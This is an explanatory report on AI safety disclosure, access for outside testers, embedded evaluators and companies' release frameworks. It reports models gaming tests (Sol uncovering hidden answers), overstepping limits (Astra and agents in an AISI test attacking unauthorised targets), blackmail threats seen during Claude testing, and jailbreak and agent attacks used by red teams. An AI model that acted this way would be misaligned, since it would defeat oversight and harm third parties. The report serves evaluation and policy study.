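According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship model's result for its other sizes and versions, so a developer that published a result only for its largest model and released nine smaller versions would have a disclosure rate of 10%. The total includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by these percentages and against treating a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test.

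The report has no comparable figure for US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would also have to include all their small and experimental ones. Mamirov and colleagues counted superficial mentions in Hugging Face model cards, so their figures are no substitute.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more relevant to the danger of a release, and it does not depend on how many small models a company releases.

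Chinese regulation probably explains part of this. SemiAnalysis says that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a large AI conference, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, which gives them little reason to publish what the rules don't require. Several people at the conference also argued that US limits on chip exports leave Chinese developers with less computing power for tests. That may be true, but people who want the limits lifted also have an interest in making that argument.

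China's rules produce other kinds of openness. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework in 2025. But reviewers praised China's requirements for content labels and incident reports, which in some respects gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies had.

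### Late and missing cards in 2025

American developers have also released major models without a system card, or published the card weeks later.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A six-page card in mid-April, with a fuller report later | The first version was experimental, and a card would follow when the model became generally available |
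| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A card dated 20 August | None at launch, though a safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation for the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card depends on not counting an experimental release as a real one. But members of the public were already using the model, so any harm could have started before the card appeared. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

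OpenAI's better argument was that a weaker model probably adds little new danger from its capabilities if the company has already published tests of a stronger one. But a weaker model can still behave worse. Later that April, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o had. In May, OpenAI published a web page of safety results for its models, which partly filled the gap in disclosure.

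The Grok 4 case shows how little outsiders can infer from a missing model card. If the adviser was right, xAI had test results in July and did not publish them for six weeks. During that time, outsiders could not tell whether the results were bad or still incomplete, or whether publishing them was a low priority.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economic theory suggests that outsiders should assume the worst when a developer withholds information. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions a seller cannot hide poor quality by saying nothing. Economists call this argument "unravelling".

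Suppose five developers have models that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points on safety. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they assume a silent developer's score is the average of all the silent ones. Every developer wants customers to think its model is as safe as possible.

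| Developers still silent | What customers assume about them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each time the better developers publish, customers think less of those that remain silent, which gives the next-best developer a reason to publish. The worst developer gains nothing by publishing, but by then customers can identify it because only it is still silent. In such a market, nobody would need a disclosure law, and customers could conclude from a missing system card that the developer was hiding poor results.

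### Why companies stay silent anyway

The AI industry does not look like this, because it breaks all the conditions that the argument needs.

First, publishing has drawbacks. Suppose it takes 25 points from each developer in the example. The developers at 90 and 70 still publish, but the one at 50 would be left with 25 if it published and 30, the average of the three silent developers, if it didn't. A mediocre developer now has the same reason to stay silent as the worst one. If publishing takes 55 points, even the best developer stays silent, and readers can no longer learn anything from a developer's silence.

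The drawbacks of disclosure for AI companies vary by subject. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that companies withhold information about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and about risks because published results could help people who sue them. Silence about training data is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since a company with an excellent safety record may have just as much to fear from a copyright claim.

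The theory also assumes that nobody can lie. If customers cannot check claims, every developer can announce a 90, including the one at 10, and customers go back to assuming 50. Developers probably seldom invent results in their system cards, but they can choose flattering tests without saying anything false, and outsiders can seldom repeat those tests. Honest developers gain less from publishing because readers have to discount their results too.

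Many customers don't notice silence, or don't draw conclusions from it. Suppose half of them rate any silent developer at 50, the average, while the other half reason as in the table. The developers at 30 and 10 can then stay silent and get an average rating of 35, which is higher than either would get by publishing.

Evidence from other markets supports this. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in US supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the high-fat ones did not, much as the theory predicts. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to show their fat content, so some shoppers had not realized from the missing label how fatty they were. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment, Jin,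 Luca and Martin likewise found that people were too trusting of those who withheld information.

AI companies with more attentive customers seem to disclose more. In the 2025 transparency index, the four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask questions. Four companies are too few to prove this, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

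Finally, a developer may have nothing to publish because it never ran the test. Suppose that each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having test results, and that customers can't tell who has them. The developers at 30 and 10 stay silent even if they have results, and any developer without results must stay silent. Silent developers then average about 41 points, not far below the overall average of 50, so those with bad results can easily hide among the untested.

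Silence is most suspicious when a company has the results, publishing them would have few drawbacks, and either the company published the same kind of result for earlier models or its competitors do so now. Some of these conditions apply to Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4, but almost none apply to a missing result for a small Chinese research model from 2021.

It may hardly matter to outsiders judging a release which explanation is right, because they lack evidence of safety whether the company hid bad results or nobody tested the model. If the model is highly capable, that lack of evidence is a reason for caution even if the company has nothing to hide.

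### Reasons for secrecy

The best-known refusal to disclose is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* from March 2023. It gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Critics objected that a company founded to share its research had left out information that other researchers needed. Yet OpenAI also published a system card describing GPT-4's risks at the same time. Since then, the leading developers have mostly done the same, disclosing more about their models' dangers than about how they built them.

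Companies gave their reasons in more detail for the 2025 index. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, together with facts about architecture and data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also said that details about training data could help people poison it by planting harmful material for the model to learn from. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

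Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold a model's design. IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power and costs, with IBM putting the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, but a company with a leading model has more to lose from imitation than they do. The argument is much weaker for safety results, because knowing that a model failed a deception test would do little to help a rival build one. Anthropic's standard sentence does not show that disclosure would be equally harmful to the company on 27 different subjects.

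Companies can often describe a security measure without weakening it, although security is a good reason to withhold some details. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

The most serious of these reasons for withholding details about a highly capable model is the risk of helping attackers. A full record of a biological-weapons test could contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to block, and anyone could use a list of successful jailbreaks until the company fixes them. Publishing test questions also makes the test less reliable, since later models may learn the answers in training.

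A developer can take a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing by giving sensitive details to a regulator or to vetted evaluators and publishing the conclusions. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties.

| Information | Main reason to withhold it | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, parameter count, computing power | Competitors could copy the design | Regulators |
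| Sources of training data | Lawsuits, and attempts to poison the data | Regulators and auditors, with a summary for the public |
| Questions and answers from weapons tests | They could help attackers and spoil later tests | Vetted evaluators |
| Working jailbreaks | Attackers could use them | Vetted evaluators, and the public after a fix |
| Which tests the developer ran, on which version, who checked them and how the results compare with the threshold | Embarrassment, and legal claims against the company | Everyone |

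Private briefings work only if the people who see the details can contradict the company in public, as METR did over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Otherwise, the company gets an endorsement that the public can't check. Regulators also need staff who can understand what they receive, and each additional copy of a secret increases the risk of a leak.

Even the public part can help attackers, who could use a high score for hacking to choose which model to try. But they could learn the same thing by using the model for a few days, whereas customers and regulators have no easy way to find out whether the developer ran the test at all.

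## Access for outside testers and researchers

Outside testers can run new tests on a model, while readers of its system card have to rely on the developer's. What the testers can find depends on how much access the developer gives them to the model and to the company.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The model as customers use it | Failures that customers will meet, and prompts that get past the safeguards |
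| Safeguards removed | A version without content filters, or without the training that makes it refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Full chain of thought | The raw reasoning text | Plans to cheat, and some cases in which the model recognises a test |
| Activations and weights | The numbers inside the model, and the ability to retrain it | Dormant abilities, and signs that the model recognises a test without writing so |
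| Documents and staff | Training data, code, internal test results, incident records and interviews | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims, and whether its procedures work |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access: "black-box" access to ordinary queries, "white-box" access to all of the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access to background information. The paper argues that queries alone are not enough. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures. A tester with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and use this to search for failures systematically.

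Testers who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter, and an attacker who gets past the filter will face only the model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers who can fine-tune the model can bring out dormant abilities, and internal documents help them trace a problem to the training data.

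*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) values queries more highly and treats them as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues want queries too, so the disagreement is mostly about when testers need deeper access. But a test shows how a model behaves in practice only if the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic learned only by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that the model would sometimes threaten blackmail, and testers can't alter activations through ordinary queries.

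### The standard in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out what outside testers should receive. The Future of Life Institute summarises the conditions in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company must give these evaluators:

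- adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information, including the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results
- enough time
- other resources, such as a computing budget and engineering support.

The company also may not store or analyse the testers' inputs and outputs without their permission. UK AISI found that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a tester with a small computing budget may underestimate a strong model.

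The institute also compared what companies did in late 2025, partly from their own survey answers.

| Company and model | Deepest access for outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version, through a programming interface | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without refusal training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks | After company review, or freely for tests run on the released model |
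| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with the filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google wrote the reports itself |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without refusal training or filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without refusal training or filters | Not stated | Freely after release |

None of these companies reported giving testers access to activations or gradients. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google and xAI gave testers the most time but did not name the testers, so readers can't judge how qualified or independent they were.

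### Who tests before release, and on what terms

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint test before a release, in November 2024. The model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the model's safeguards should have prevented.

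Early access can help testers find weaknesses after launch. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, before OpenAI released it, and then attacked the released version. The team found two weaknesses that it first thought were useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

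Private testers include nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and commercial security firms. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, including Microsoft's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws) and Gray Swan, which tested jailbreaks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes hacking tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. These tests are closer to real attacks than specially built puzzles are.

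The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments are meant to check developers' claims and add expertise. Its members use them "where appropriate", and under a voluntary system the developer decides when that is. Testers can have little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5.

Google pays its outside testers, while METR took no money for its work on Opus 5.5. An unpaid tester has less reason to please the company, but still needs its goodwill to get access to the next model.

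Confidentiality terms limit what testers can tell the public. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the later Sol both needed OpenAI's approval. For Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

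The table above shows a related problem at OpenAI. Testers could publish freely about the released model, which anyone can examine, but needed approval for work on versions that only they had seen.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

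Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it uncovered hidden tests or information about the expected answer in some tasks. The result therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
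| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of the same length, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Since a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, these tasks are longer than the horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and shorter under the third.

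METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR disclosed that it based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the outside check relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

The test was more informative about Sol's behaviour than about its ability. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra later received far fewer serious flags than Sol. METR had already said that ordinary testing before release cannot rule out better concealment, because ruling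 it out requires deep access to internal systems.

METR reported no change to Sol's release as a result of its work, and its conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to make one.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Astra never attacked forbidden systems, while Sol often did.

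UK AISI got the opposite ranking. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. It published the finding on 28 September, and The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be more than four standard errors even with only 100 independent runs per model.

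Both results may be right. In the AISI scenario that Astra's system card reported, clearer instructions to stay off the internet almost ended the model's attacks. The rate there without those instructions was 12%, not 29.2%, so the two figures must come from different runs or different ways of counting. But the effect of the instructions suggests that Astra is better than Sol at respecting stated limits and worse at inferring unstated ones. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that OpenAI's simulation of coding work flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, even though Astra received fewer flags overall.

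OpenAI already had results from AISI's test when it launched Astra on 3 September, and it included them in the system card. Customers could learn from them to state explicitly what the model must leave alone. The results also showed that support for the claim "better aligned" depended on the test.

### Researchers who test after release

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but a company's terms of service may forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. Researchers who break the terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows disclosure rules.

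In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promises not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy, and waives any terms of service that would interfere with research under it. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, test only the systems the policy covers and stop if they come across other people's data. They must also keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of a report.

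OpenAI wrote the policy for security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. A researcher who gets a model to give dangerous advice, or shows that it deceives users, can't be sure of the same protection. Such findings may also embarrass the company more, so the researcher needs that protection more. A 90-day limit that applied automatically would be safer than one that OpenAI only aims to meet.

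Independent testers can also use the same test to track models from several companies, which makes results easier to compare than those in system cards. Because METR had tested other public models in the same way, it could say that Sol's cheating rate was unusually high. AISI and CAISI have jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. However, these tests are vulnerable to the same problems as others. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

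### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model only shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also recognise the final test as a test. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators start with a developer's specific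 safety claims and try to verify or disprove them.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The two most detailed arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
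| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
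| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, adds that METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

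Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. This right will matter for anything Apollo learns from OpenAI staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

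The other three assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to test its monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

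Critics said this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme might satisfy the September White House accord, in which companies agreed to outside assessment. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge, and he is right, because ordinary employees don't need their employer to approve which colleagues they talk to.

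A dispute in October may make OpenAI's staff more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, so the private interviews METR has asked for are important.

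### Capture, capacity and security

Capture means that an evaluator comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. AI companies choose their evaluators, can decline to invite them back, and sometimes have business ties with them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, one of its embedded evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

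Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors can examine. This is a good reason not to call the programme an audit, but the findings still have some value. Readers can judge them better if the evaluator is free to publish unfavourable results and name what it was not allowed to see. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to this than Apollo's at OpenAI. Under both arrangements, the company still chooses its evaluator, and changing that would probably require outside funding or a mandatory audit.

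Even a fully independent team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners.

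The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. METR reported that the AI agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per item. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers saying that these agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong. A small team can still investigate a narrow claim properly, which favours Apollo's approach, but a lack of findings on other questions should not reassure anyone.

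Security is the companies' main argument for limiting access. Evaluators may work with several competitors, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture for this reason and keeps the embedded team's work separate from METR's other researchers. The worry is reasonable, but Casper and colleagues describe ways to give deep access without handing over the model. Testers can run their own analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room under legal penalties for leaks. Security is therefore a better reason to control access than to refuse it.

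Testing itself can also be dangerous. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during one of its hacking evaluations. In 10 of 122 runs with several models, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol with its hacking filters disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

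Versions without safeguards reveal the most about a model's abilities, but they do the most damage if they escape from a test. AISI responded by tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts, according to SecurityBrief UK. It is also reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on the model's good behaviour. Developers have had similar accidents, so denying outsiders access would not remove this risk. A developer that hands over an unrestricted model should check the tester's containment first, and testers need the money and engineers to make containment work.

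## What company rules and laws require before release

Test findings, or the lack of them, affect a release only if a rule specifies what should follow. Suppose a company wants to launch a model, but tests of whether it could help someone build weapons are still unclear. A strict rule would make the company wait until it knows more. A reporting rule would let it launch if it published what it tested and how unclear the results were. A compromise would let it launch only with the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Companies' own frameworks contain some of all three kinds of rule, while laws so far mostly require reports.

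### How three companies decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow roughly the same sequence. Staff test the model, compare the results with capability thresholds and choose safeguards. Others in the company then review the case, and senior leadership makes the decision. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies also set conditions under which a company would halt development or release because its safeguards are insufficient.

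| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Capability and alignment tests, some of them by outsiders | Automated tests, with deeper studies where needed | Tests throughout the model's life |
| Compare | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels |
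| Choose safeguards | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Plans prepared in advance for each level |
| Review | Employees, and usually trusted outsiders | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance |
| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | The company itself |

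Anthropic's procedure centres on risk reports, which its experts draft and other employees check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some board members. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway.

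Under Anthropic's procedure, no particular missing test result automatically stops a release, because the company writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if the public version of a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out information that matters to the risk. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but may decide before they finish.

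The thresholds can also change. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider its threshold for automated research crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue instead of accelerating. The new wording is easier to apply because people can observe the actual pace of progress but have to guess what it would have been without AI. But AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress were declining.

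OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision.

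In principle, this rule can block a release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because without a set level of confidence that its filters must meet, the company can't fail the requirement for having weak evidence that they work.

Google's Critical Capability Levels are points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind promises to detect when a model reaches such a level and to prepare safeguards beforehand. In September 2025 Google added that it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. Earlier that year, it said it aims to tell government authorities if a model at such a level poses an unmitigated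 and material risk to public safety, but only where this would help the development of safe AI (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, considers the update an improvement overall but finds its new section on governance thin. The framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

At all three companies, then, the people who make the final decision work for the company that profits from the release.

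### Treating "cannot rule out" as "reached"

One fairly strict way companies handle uncertainty about capability is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had reached a threshold whenever tests can't show that it hasn't. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4's weapons-related capabilities, and OpenAI did it two months later with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company required its strictest security for work on Astra because it had determined that the model "may" have Critical hacking abilities.

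Whether this is sensible depends on how often the suspicion is correct. Suppose ten models have unclear results and two of them are in fact dangerous. Stronger safeguards lose 1 unit per model, through slower service and refusals of harmless requests. Without them, each dangerous model causes an expected harm of 20 units. Precaution then costs 10 units and prevents 40. In general, it pays if

s × H > c,

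where s is the share of unclear models that are dangerous, H is the harm that the safeguards prevent in each of those, and c is what the safeguards cost per model. In this example precaution is worthwhile if more than one unclear model in twenty is dangerous. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the share has to be above one in ten.

Safeguards can use substantial computing power and delay research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and in August many of its research tasks remained paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. A clear test result below the threshold lets a company avoid these burdens, which gives it a good reason to improve its tests.

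Precautionary classification does not help with every kind of uncertainty, however. A company that is unsure whether a model can help build a weapon can add filters, but treating the model as more dangerous won't show whether those filters work. The approach also requires stronger safeguards to apply. If none exist yet, treating the threshold as reached means stopping, which puts the company under pressure to find that the model falls just short of it.

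In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. This was cautious, although the company took on only the extra analysis and did not declare the threshold reached. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

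### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pause pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer contains that unconditional promise.

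Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on several developers, so a careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones in the lead. It would also lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The company now promises to delay development and release in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

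| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |

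Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision open. Neither promise applies in the situation that worries people most, where several companies are closely matched and some of them are careless.

A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and argued that the earlier text had clearly presented the policy as unconditional. The 2025 version's wording supports that reading. However, the old pledge was always less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite its own policy.

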